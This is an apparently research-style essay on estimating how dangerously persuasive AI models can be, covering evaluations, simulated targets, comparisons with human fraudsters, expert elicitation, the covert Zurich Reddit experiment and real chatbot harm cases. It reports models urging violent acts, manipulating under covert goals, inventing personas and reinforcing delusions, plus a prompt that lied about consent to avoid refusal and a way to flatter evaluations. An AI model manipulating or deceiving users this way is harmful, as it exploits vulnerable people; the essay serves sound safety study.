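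These results are hard to turn into a forecast. The earlier example of safety margins assumed that danger begins at 30 points, and the best single model in the 2025 experiments scored 11.76. If only size mattered, each tenfold increase in computation would add 1.59 points, and reaching 30 would take more than eleven such increases, which is out of the question. If OpenAI's change to GPT-4o were typical, models would gain 3.5 points about every eight months and reach 30 in the summer of 2028. The first forecast considers only size, which was not the factor that made the most difference and had no reliable effect among the commercial models. The second rests on one comparison between two versions of one model.

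Results published in 2026 suggest that AI persuasiveness is still rising, but they do not show by how much. In the debating experiments, AI systems moved people by an average of 13.9 points, two points more than the highest average for any single model in the political experiments of 2025. But Hackenburg and colleagues had asked debaters to choose the ten issues on which they expected to be most persuasive, and had given every AI the information strategy that had worked best before. The conversations also lasted longer. Any of these differences could account for the increase.

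The conspiracy experiments suggest faster growth. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in a theory almost twice as much as the standard GPT-4o had, though the two models came from different companies and talked with separately recruited participants. But Google DeepMind found no increase in its largest odds ratio between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A forecaster could therefore predict rapid growth or none, depending on which pair of models they compared.

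Researchers could find out by running every major new model through a fixed set of issues, instructions and control conversations, and publishing a prediction for each model before testing it. They would need to include the same old model in every round, because people's reactions to chatbots may change too. If GPT-4o moved people by 9 points one year and 6 the next, a new model that scored 9 in the second year would be more persuasive than GPT-4o, even though its score only matched GPT-4o's from the year before.

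Even an accurate forecast of this kind would cover only changes of opinion on ordinary political questions. Hackenburg and colleagues note earlier evidence that a chatbot's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated, and that information-packed conversations, which change attitudes most, are less effective at getting people to take political action. A company that trains its models to supply more facts may therefore push up the measured trend without making them any better at getting someone to hand over their savings. A company that trains a chatbot to be an affectionate companion could make it better at getting the savings without pushing up the trend.

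Researchers can test for this within the rules by giving the same dozen models several tasks, such as changing a participant's opinion, winning a $3 donation and winning $20 of the participant's own money. If the models ranked in the same order on every task, a rising trend on the easiest task would be a reason to worry about the hardest. If the order changed between the $3 and $20 tasks, there would be little basis for using either to predict which models would be best at persuading someone to give up their savings.

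## Inferring from simulated people, human persuaders and expert estimates

Researchers can try to talk a simulated person into anything, because no real person would be harmed. One language model is the persuader being tested, and a second plays the target, following instructions that describe a person and their starting belief. After the models exchange a few messages, the researchers examine what the persuader wrote or ask the second model what the simulated person now believes.

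### Testing harmful topics without a victim

FAR.AI's Attempt-to-Persuade Eval works this way. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2025) introduced it with 600 topics, divided equally among harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and plainly harmful acts such as torture and human trafficking.

GPT-4o played a person who disagreed with the statement, with a starting belief of at most 20 on a 100-point scale. The persuader had three turns to argue for the statement, and GPT-4o also judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade. Every model argued for the harmless statements, but their first replies on the plainly harmful ones differed widely:

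| Persuader | Plainly harmful topics |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Attempted persuasion on 59 of 100 |
| Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attempted persuasion on about 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | Attempted persuasion on over 15% of topics about physical violence, but refused those about human trafficking |
| o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 8B | Refused almost always on subjects such as violence, trafficking and torture |

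GPT-4o refused every time the researchers asked it directly for help with the same acts. Its safeguards stopped it from helping a user plan a murder, but often didn't stop it from urging the user to commit one. Newer GPT and Claude models did much better in the later FAR.AI tests.

Kowal and colleagues counted attempts to persuade and ignored whether the simulated person came to agree. They doubted that a language model responds to persuasion as people do, and they noted that an argument that fails with one person may succeed with another. The test therefore measures only how readily a model attempts persuasion. The judging model matched human labels of whether a message was an attempt 84% of the time. But when the researchers told persuaders to argue at one of 100 levels of intensity, the judging model could not identify the level better than chance.

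Propensity can also depend on which model plays the target. GPT-4o, as the persuader, refused 28% of the harmful topics when the target was another copy of GPT-4o and 19% when the target was Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google DeepMind found a bigger gap between simulated and real people in its 2026 study. When the researchers told Gemini 3 Pro to manipulate, it used manipulative cues in 64.5% of its replies to simulated participants, about twice the rate with real ones. When it had only a covert goal, the rate with simulated participants was 22.3%, about two and a half times the rate with real ones. The researchers think simulated participants probably behave differently in conversation. A developer that relied on the simulation alone would have overestimated how much manipulation real users saw.

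### Whether simulated people change their minds like real ones

A simulation can estimate efficacy only if the target model responds to the same arguments as a person would, and by the same amount. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 British adults for their positions on three subjects, such as universal basic income, before and after reading three Reddit comments on each. Participants answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Six language models then played each participant, using that person's demographic details, personality scores and starting position.

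Five of the six models showed no systematic lean to one side. Their predictions for individuals were less accurate, with an average error of 0.6 to 0.8 of a step, while the sixth model had an average error of 0.9. The models changed position more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, and most produced too few extreme opinions.

These errors matter a great deal for the worst case. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 real people move by three steps, while 300 out of 1,000 simulated people move by one step, and everyone else stays put. The average shift is 0.3 steps in both groups. But nobody in the simulation has completely changed their mind, and people who do may be the most likely to do something drastic. A simulation with this bias could make the imaginary model B, which ruins one user in 1,000, look harmless.

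The simulations also depended on knowing each person's initial position. When the models had to guess it, they could not predict the final position, and demographic and personality details did not consistently help. This is a serious problem for simulating the people whom review boards keep out of experiments. A researcher can tell a model to play a lonely 70-year-old widower, but would also need to know what he believed before anyone tried to persuade him.

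Long relationships add another difficulty, which Pohl and colleagues call simulation drift. Each day of a simulated romance starts from the beliefs the model produced the day before, so errors carry over. A bias of one point a day on a 100-point scale would be hard to notice in a single session but could add up to 90 points over three months.

Researchers could still use simulated people to pick the most persuasive of thousands of messages for an experiment with volunteers. But the models in this study were poor at predicting which comments people would find convincing, so simulated people might discard the most dangerous messages.

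Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) compared real and simulated people message by message in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. Participants rated their belief after each message from GPT-5, and the researchers sorted 84 of them into two groups. The 44 people in one group ended about 4 points closer to GPT-5's position. The 40 in the other moved a long way early on, drifted partly back, and ended about 44 points closer. The average across both groups was about 23 points, which is far from typical of either.

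Ordinary simulated people did not reproduce these patterns, and they responded too readily to a naive persuader. The researchers therefore built a simulated person around a Bayesian network, which is a set of linked beliefs with rules for how the probability of one depends on the others. Suppose the simulated person thinks there is a 60% chance that short videos reduce people's attention span. If they do, the person thinks it 70% likely that social media makes people stupid, and otherwise 30% likely. The person's overall belief that social media makes people stupid is then:

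0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54%

If a message raises the 60% to 80%, the overall belief rises to 62% (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%). A language model splits each message into separate claims and identifies the beliefs they affect. The network then updates, and a language model writes the simulated person's reply.

Moore and colleagues had another language model rate how human each conversation looked. Conversations with this simulated person scored 81 out of 100, compared with 80 for real people and about 65 for ordinary simulated people. But a conversation can look human even if the simulated person gives in where a real one would refuse. The team also found that the choice of simulated person changed how persuaders ranked, so a developer could make its model look less dangerous by choosing a favourable target.

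### Checking a simulation

All these comparisons used volunteers in permitted experiments. Researchers can measure how real people respond to a comment about basic income and adjust a simulation until it matches. They can also simulate experiments that would be forbidden, such as asking people for their life savings, but they cannot check those simulations against real responses.

Suppose a simulation predicts that 12% of people will give up a $3 bonus and 2.4% will hand over their savings. A real experiment finds that 10% give up the bonus, so the researchers reduce both predictions by a sixth, to 10% and 2%. The second correction assumes that the simulation is wrong by the same proportion about savings as about the bonus, but the errors could easily differ. Developers train models to be careful about money, so a model playing a victim may refuse a transfer that a real victim would make.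 They also train models to be agreeable, which could have the opposite effect.

Researchers can test part of this assumption by holding back some of the permitted data. They could adjust a simulation using data from people under 60, then check whether it predicts how older people respond. If it fails, they have little reason to trust its predictions about someone during a psychotic episode. Accurate predictions would be more encouraging, though healthy older volunteers are still more like younger ones than like someone with psychosis.

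Real-world records could extend the checks. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares models' reactions with those of people on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, who mark the arguments that changed their minds. Researchers could do something similar with real fraud messages by replaying each conversation up to the request for money and checking whether the simulated victim pays. They would also need conversations in which the target refused, because otherwise a simulated victim that always paid would appear perfect.

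### The human benchmark

Humans have already done some of the things that researchers may not test. This suggests another way to reason about AI:

1. AI systems persuade better than expert humans at tasks that review boards permit.
2. Some humans have talked other people into ruin, through fraud, cults or coercive relationships.
3. Skill at the permitted tasks carries over to the ruinous ones.

If all three premises are true, AI could presumably talk people into ruin as well, perhaps more effectively than humans do.

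Most of the evidence for the first premise comes from four debating and fundraising experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The experiments involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were writing to a human or an AI. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, debaters who had competed at world championships, and professional canvassers.

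The researchers gave the humans considerable help. Debaters researched the issues in advance, practised for about an hour and a half and competed for bonuses of £1,000. For the second experiment, they also received a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at important moments. The 19 canvassers in the third experiment had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The AI systems still did better in every comparison:

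| Human persuaders | AI's lead within the same experiment |
|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 6.0 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers, on political issues | 5.9 points |
| Professional canvassers, on donations | 14.7 pence out of £1 |

No individual human in the first two experiments outperformed the AI average. For the donation experiment, the researchers hired canvassers from a firm that had once raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and asked them to raise money for the same charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated more.

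This is strong evidence that AI beats these experts in short text conversations between strangers. But the experts were not fraudsters, and if a successful con artist is much more persuasive than a champion debater, an AI could beat the debater and still be less persuasive than the con artist. Hackenburg and colleagues say that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested.

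### How fraudsters ruin people

Romance-baiting scams show how people talk others into financial ruin. A stranger befriends or courts someone online, gains their trust over weeks or months, and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. Losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 people who had worked in or around these operations and with five victims.

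Cults and abusive relationships can do even worse damage, but they are less useful for judging how persuasive a chatbot could be. Cult leaders and abusers often combine persuasion with threats, violence or physical control, so it is hard to tell how much they achieve by words alone.

The romance scams do not seem to depend on rare talent. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on making contact and building trust. Criminals had trafficked many of these workers or tricked them into the job. The workers followed scripts, and even those without experience could start quickly. Once a victim trusted them, they passed the conversation to senior staff, who stole the money. Victims saw false profits on a trading platform and could often withdraw some real money at first, which made the investment look genuine.

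If inexperienced workers can do most of this from a script, a chatbot might be dangerous just by following the script patiently, even if it is no more persuasive than the best con artist. However, the scammers' success also depends on the organisation around them. They contact many people and drop those who have little money or seem hard to manipulate. Suppose one person in 10,000 would lose their savings to a scammer, but screening produces a group in which one in 50 would. The scammers would then succeed 200 times as often without being any more persuasive. A chatbot would need similar screening, and a convincing fake platform, to match their results.

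### Whether the skill carries over

AI systems appear to persuade better than humans largely because they supply more information quickly, since the AI that Hackenburg and colleagues limited to a human debater's pace only tied with the coached debaters. This weakens the claim that skill at permitted tasks carries over to fraud, because a romance scammer has months to win each victim's trust and little need to argue quickly. Speed would help a criminal hold many more conversations at once, which would increase the number of potential victims but not the effect on each one.

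The same experiments contain some evidence that the skill would carry over. At human speed, the AI lost its lead but was still as persuasive as elite debaters. In the fundraising experiment, participants rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, and gave it higher scores for stirring emotions and for asking them to commit to more and more. These ratings may partly reflect a halo effect, in which people who found the AI convincing rated everything about it more highly.

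False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones. How strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Fraud relies on people failing to notice lies, so this lack of correlation is more relevant to the worst case than the AI's lead in debating.

The true effects of individual human persuaders of the same type varied little in these experiments, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. A short conversation about policy may therefore not reveal the skills that make one fraudster better than another, and a con artist who took part might have scored much like everyone else.

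How well an AI's skill at permitted persuasion predicts its skill at fraud depends on how strongly the two are correlated. As a rough example, suppose an AI is better than about 98% of people at permitted persuasion, or two standard deviations above average. If the correlation is 0.3, the best guess is that the AI is 0.6 standard deviations above average at fraud, or better than about 73% of people. If the correlation is 0.9, it would be better than about 96%. But a correlation measured among people might not apply to AI. People who argue well may also be good at fraud because both require understanding other people, whereas the AI's lead in arguments depended on how much it could write.

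Gressel and colleagues tested the link more directly. For a week, 22 participants each exchanged messages with a human operator and an AI that imitated the way people text, believing both were human. They trusted the AI more and complied with its requests 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human operators.

The study had so few participants that each rate could be wrong by 15 or 20 percentage points. But the AI imitated human texting, so its success is unlikely to be due to long, rapid, information-packed messages. This makes the study more relevant to fraud than the debating experiments are. However, it tested only the trust-building stage. Scam operations give the final stage to senior staff, perhaps because it requires different skills.

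On this evidence, a chatbot could probably do the work of low-level staff in a romance scam about as well as they do. The evidence that it could carry out the theft better than an experienced criminal is much weaker. The benchmark also gives no estimate of how many people would lose their savings.

### Asking experts for probabilities

Developers can ask experts for such an estimate. Google DeepMind already uses expert judgement when it decides how close a model is to a danger threshold. A more formal method is structured elicitation, which engineers and volcanologists have used to estimate the risk of events too rare to count. It usually has five steps:

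1. The organisers turn a vague concern into a question with a definite answer. "Is this model dangerously persuasive?" could become "If the model spent three months trying to defraud 10,000 people who live alone, how many would send it at least $1,000?"
2. They choose experts with different kinds of knowledge, such as fraud investigators, psychologists and people who test AI models, and give them all the same evidence.
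3. Each expert privately gives a low, a middle and a high estimate. For example, they might think there is a 5% chance that the true answer is below their low estimate and a 5% chance that it is above their high one.
4. The experts see one another's answers and reasons without names attached, discuss them, and then answer again in private.
5. The organisers combine the final answers.

Experts who answer privately are less likely to copy the most senior or confident person in the group. Asking them for a range also shows the developer how unsure they are. An expert who answers "between 1 and 500 people" is very unsure, which the developer could not tell from a single estimate of 20.

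How organisers combine the answers can change the decision. Suppose five experts put the chance that a model is dangerous at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 40%. The mean is 10.6%, but the median is 2%. A developer that adds safeguards whenever the chance is above about 5%, as in the earlier example, would add them if it used the mean but not the median.

### Why nobody can score the experts

Organisers would like to give more weight to experts who are well calibrated. When such an expert gives many events a 10% chance each, about 10% of them happen. Weather forecasters can become well calibrated because they soon find out whether it rained. Organisers often check other experts by asking them test questions whose answers the organisers already know.

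Ethics review rules out any experiment that could establish whether a model is dangerously persuasive, which is what researchers most need to know about worst-case persuasion. Suppose one expert thinks that any given model has a 1% chance of being dangerous, and another thinks the chance is 10%. If 50 models could be tested conclusively, the first expert would expect to find zero or one dangerous model, and the second would expect about five. The chance of finding none would be 61% if the first expert were right, but only 0.5% if the second were, so the results could settle much of their disagreement.

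Organisers can instead take test questions from permitted research. Before a study's results come out, they could ask experts how much a new model will increase donations, or how much of its effect on opinion will remain after ten months. This would identify experts who are generally overconfident. If an expert's 90% ranges contain the right answer only half the time, the organisers should widen those ranges or give them less weight. But as with simulated people, passing a test on permitted cases doesn't show that an expert will be right about forbidden ones. Someone who accurately predicts small changes in political opinion may know little about how an isolated person responds to months of affection.

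Agreement among experts can also be misleading. Ten experts who all base their views on the same short experiments may provide little more information than one. They may also share a bias that psychologists call the third-person effect, in which people tend to believe that persuasive messages influence others more than themselves. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* uses this effect as a baseline for judging language models. An expert who feels hard to fool might overestimate how easily a chatbot would fool everyone else.

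Organisers can reduce guesswork by dividing a question into steps. Suppose a fraudster's chatbot writes to a million people. Researchers might be able to measure that 2% reply, that 20% of those are still talking after a month, and that 10% of those make a small payment. That leaves 400 people, and the experts have to estimate only how many of them would go on to lose their savings. If they answer "between 5% and 50%", the estimate is 20 to 200 victims. The range is still wide, but all of the uncertainty comes from the last step.

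For that step, the best experts may be people who have taken part in real frauds from start to finish. The insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed included 30 higher-level figures, such as team leaders and compound managers. They might know roughly how many victims who make a first payment end up ruined. Investigators could check their estimates against seized records, though those records would describe human fraudsters rather than AI.

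## Evidence from covert experiments and real incidents

Some evidence about AI persuasion comes from people who never agreed to be studied. It includes a covert experiment on a debate forum and the growing record of people who came to harm after talking with chatbots.

### The Zurich experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People who post an opinion there award a "delta" to replies that make them reconsider it.

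The anonymous team's extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes randomly assigning each new post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, a version of GPT-4o trained on past delta-winning comments wrote the reply. For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted it, usually after about 15 minutes.

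| Condition | Replies that won a delta | 95% interval | Percentile among regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% | 98.7 |
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% | 99.4 |
| Community aligned | 9% | 5–14% | 88.9 |
| Human replies | 3% | 2–3% | |

Personalisation added almost nothing. The lead over humans looks very large, but the team had no randomised human control group. It also excluded posts that were later deleted, which cut the sample from 1,061 posts to 478. If authors who changed their minds were more likely to leave their posts up, the success rates are too high.

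If the three groups were about equal in size, we estimate that the 478 posts produced around 70 deltas. If the deleted posts produced none, the rate across all posts was 6.6%. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%. Both rates are still more than twice the human rate, but the team did not report whether the human rate also excluded deleted posts.

### Invented lives

The forum's moderators report in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that the accounts used false identities, including those of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

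In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators released with Reddit's permission. They used a language model to label the tactics, and they or human annotators checked samples of the labels. The accounts claimed a demographic, professional or personal identity in 43% of comments and appealed to first-hand experience, which a chatbot doesn't have, in 65%. They disagreed with or corrected the other person in 93% and cited outside sources in 75%. In earlier studies of the forum, most human replies made no claim to authority.

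The data can't show whether the lies explain the success. The team did not randomly assign some accounts to lie and others to be honest, and the released comments are not labeled with the model or condition that produced them.

The researchers also lied to a model. Their profiling prompt, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, stated that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", probably to stop the model from refusing. A fraudster could use the same trick, so a test in which a model refuses an honest request may underestimate what it would do for a dishonest user.

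### A committee that could only advise

The study went through ethics review. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, a University of Zurich researcher presented it to a faculty committee in April 2024 as one of four planned studies, and the only one with AI bots. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging". 404 Media reports that the committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

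The researchers told nobody about the experiment until it was over, and they broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI. They wrote that the committee had "approved" the study, but the committee's advice was not binding, so this meant much less than approval by an American review board. The university says the lead researcher had left by September 2024 and began the experiment after leaving. The CMV Mod Team says the researchers switched from the "values based arguments" in their original plan to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

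The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, who told the forum's members about the experiment on 26 April. Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the forum, which depends on members trusting that they are arguing with people. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands.

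The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. The researchers at first defended the deception as necessary, but later apologised and decided not to publish. One of them wrote that the team was receiving dozens of death threats, according to The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025).

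The experiment caused outrage, but its conditions were still far from the worst case. Although the researchers deceived users and did not ask for their consent, they kept the stakes low. The accounts argued about pit bulls, living with one's parents and diversity programmes, a researcher screened each comment for harmful content, and a persuaded poster only had to award a delta. The researchers did not select vulnerable targets, ask for money or spend months on one person.

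### From the 78th to the 98th percentile

In Linch's comparison, GPT-4o scored at the 98th percentile in the covert study and at about the 78th in OpenAI's own test, which used posts from the same forum. The 20-point gap does not necessarily show how much persuasive power tests miss because of ethics rules.

OpenAI's *o1 system card* explains how the company got its figure, and the two studies turn out to differ in almost every respect:

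| | OpenAI's test | Zurich study |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged the replies | Raters reading someone else's post | The author of the post |
| Measure | Persuasiveness score from 1 to 5 | Whether the author awarded a delta |
| Meaning of the percentile | Chance that a random AI reply outscores a random human one | Share of regular users with a lower success rate |
| Human comparison | Existing replies chosen as persuasive | Users with at least 30 comments in the previous year |
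| AI system | GPT-4o | A mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B |
| Selection | None reported | Best of 16 drafts, and no deleted posts |

GPT-4o wrote all the replies only in the community-aligned condition, where a specially trained version of it reached the 89th percentile. The 98th-percentile result therefore can't be attributed to GPT-4o alone.

The two definitions of a percentile could produce the whole gap by themselves, even if the AI deceived no one. Suppose we could score every comment for persuasiveness, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points for humans and AI alike. Each person writes some good comments and some bad ones, so people's averages would vary less, say with a standard deviation of 5. Suppose also that the AI's average is 11 points above the human average. A random AI comment would then beat a random human comment 78% of the time,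 because the difference between two comments has a standard deviation of about 14 points. But the AI's average would be 2.2 standard deviations above a typical person's average, near the 99th percentile.

OpenAI's other results make the comparison even less reliable. The *o3 mini system card* uses the same test and places GPT-4o in the 80th to 90th percentile range, about where the Zurich team's GPT-4o condition ended up. But the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a survey of more than 3,800 people in which conversations with the AI changed opinions only 65% as much as conversations with a human did. The covert study therefore suggests that ethics rules make experiments understate AI persuasiveness by a great deal or not at all, depending on which permitted result we compare it with.

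Researchers can study some kinds of secrecy with participants' consent. For example, an Oxford ethics committee and the UK AI Security Institute's research board let Hackenburg and colleagues hide whether the persuader was an AI. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes another experiment, with 955 participants, in which GPT-4o reduced belief in conspiracy theories and other doubtful ideas whether or not people recognised it as AI. Hiding that the persuader is an AI may therefore add little to its persuasiveness. Researchers could test the effect of invented identities by randomly allowing or forbidding the AI to use them in conversations with people who have agreed to be misled.

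### When chatbot users come to harm

Real incidents cover many more of the conditions that review boards rule out, such as long contact, vulnerable people and severe harm, though the quality of the evidence varies.

A 2025 case report in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* describes a 60-year-old man who developed bromide poisoning after consulting ChatGPT about cutting chloride from his diet. He had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months and arrived at hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. The doctors never saw his conversation, but when they put a similar question to an older version of ChatGPT, it named bromide as a substitute and gave no specific health warning.

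**Delusion.** The same year, the New York Times examined the transcripts of Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness. Over about 300 hours of conversation in three weeks, ChatGPT encouraged his false belief that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. He repeatedly asked whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT reassured him. He began to let go of the belief after consulting Google's Gemini.

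Reuters reported in 2025 on Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old American with cognitive impairment after a stroke. A Meta chatbot with a flirtatious female persona told him it was real and gave him an address in New York. He fell on his way to meet it and died of his injuries.

**Suicide.** In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The complaint alone doesn't establish that the parents' allegations are true.

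Former workers in Southeast Asian scam compounds told Reuters in 2025 that they had used ChatGPT to write to their targets. People ran these frauds, so the cases show that chatbots are useful to criminals, but not what a chatbot could achieve by itself.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on an AI agent that had pressured a real software maintainer without success.

### What an incident can establish

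A single case can show that an outcome is possible if the chatbot really contributed to it. It can therefore raise the lower bound on worst-case persuasive capability well above anything shown in a permitted experiment, where the most an American could lose was a few dollars. In most of these cases, nobody had told the chatbot to harm the user. By the subset argument, the same model could do at least as much under a fraudster's instructions.

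It is easiest to show that a chatbot caused an action when few people would have taken that action otherwise. Almost nobody seasons food with sodium bromide, so the chatbot's advice is a likely explanation, even without the transcript. Suicide is far more common, and a teenager in despair may be in danger whether or not he talks to a chatbot. A transcript can show that the chatbot's replies were terrible, but this doesn't establish that he would have lived without them.

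A proven case is better evidence of how severe the harm can be than of how likely the chatbot is to cause it. Suppose investigators prove that a chatbot caused ten deaths among 100 million users. The average added risk is at least about 1 in 10 million, so at least one user's risk must have risen by that much. But the deaths are compatible with the chatbot having raised one victim's risk from 1% to 90%, and also with it having raised a million people's risk by 1 in 100,000 each.

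A collection of incidents can't give a rate unless we also know how many people were exposed. If lawyers and reporters find 50 cases of delusion, those could be 50 among a million heavy users or among a billion. The true number of cases could also be higher than 50, because many victims never come forward and some don't know that a chatbot deceived them.

A comparison group matters just as much. If a harmless chatbot had 100 million users, and 1 in 10,000 people had a first psychotic episode each year, about 10,000 users would have one each year by coincidence. Many would probably have discussed their delusions with the chatbot, leaving transcripts that looked like evidence that it had caused the episodes.

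### Counting in the logs

Developers can supply the missing count of users from their own logs. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, those percentages represent about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

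The people in these numbers were in trouble, but not necessarily because of ChatGPT. Some will have turned to the chatbot because they were already ill, and it may have helped them. We can't tell whether its overall effect was good or bad without knowing how these people would have fared without it.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and other Anthropic researchers used automated tools to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs about reality, value judgements or actions. They found severe potential for such distortion in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. This is a rate per conversation, so a thousand such cases could involve a thousand people once each or 20 people 50 times each. The second pattern would be more worrying for the worst case. The logs also usually don't show what the user went on to do.

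A developer could add a comparison group by randomly assigning users to one of two model versions it already considers fit for release, then counting the worrying conversations with each. If one version produced 12 such conversations per 10,000 users and the other produced 8, the difference between the versions would have caused the gap, as long as the detection tools worked equally well on both. The comparison would not show how those users would have fared without a chatbot.

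### Whether to use data gathered without consent

The Zurich team withdrew its draft, but copies remain public. The CMV Mod Team argues that researchers should not be able to publish results obtained this way, because publication would encourage others to experiment on communities without permission. The people involved also never agreed to take part, and because the forum was debriefed only afterwards, they could not leave the experiment while it was running.

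The scientific loss may be small. Christian Tarsney, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Atlantic that the main finding, that AI is more persuasive than most people, agrees with laboratory experiments. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a Swiss research ethics commission, doubts the quality of the work and told Swissinfo that "bad science is bad ethics".

Withholding the results, however, doesn't undo the deception, and it prevents other scientists from checking a striking claim that has already spread. The Atlantic calls this "its own sort of shame". Jaidka and Ahmed argue that ignoring such episodes doesn't reduce the risk, and that rules for persuasive AI should rest on documented behaviour. If the comments show how readily models invent a trauma to win an argument, the forum's own members are among those who would benefit from knowing it.

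Much of this conflict disappears if outsiders may study the material but the original team may not benefit from it. Jaidka and Ahmed used only the AI-written text, which the community's moderators had released, so their paper did not expose the people who had been deceived or reward the researchers who deceived them. That use seems reasonable. Using the success rates is harder to defend, because they come from the reactions of people who never consented, and flaws in the design limit what anyone can learn from them.

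Refusing publication also deters only those who want to publish, since a company can use its results internally whether or not a journal would accept them. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which condemns the Zurich study in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), thinks companies are probably running many more unethical experiments with even less oversight. It therefore wants regulators and the industry to support transparency about digital experiments on the public.

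Existing posts and logs raise a milder version of the problem, because nobody manipulated the users to collect them, but people may still object. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* reports that a British team retracted a paper that used Reddit posts after complaints, although the team said it had ethical approval. Developers could ask users in advance whether researchers may study their conversations. But people who are ashamed, paranoid or secretly attached to a chatbot may be the least likely to agree, and researchers would learn the most about the worst case from their conversations.
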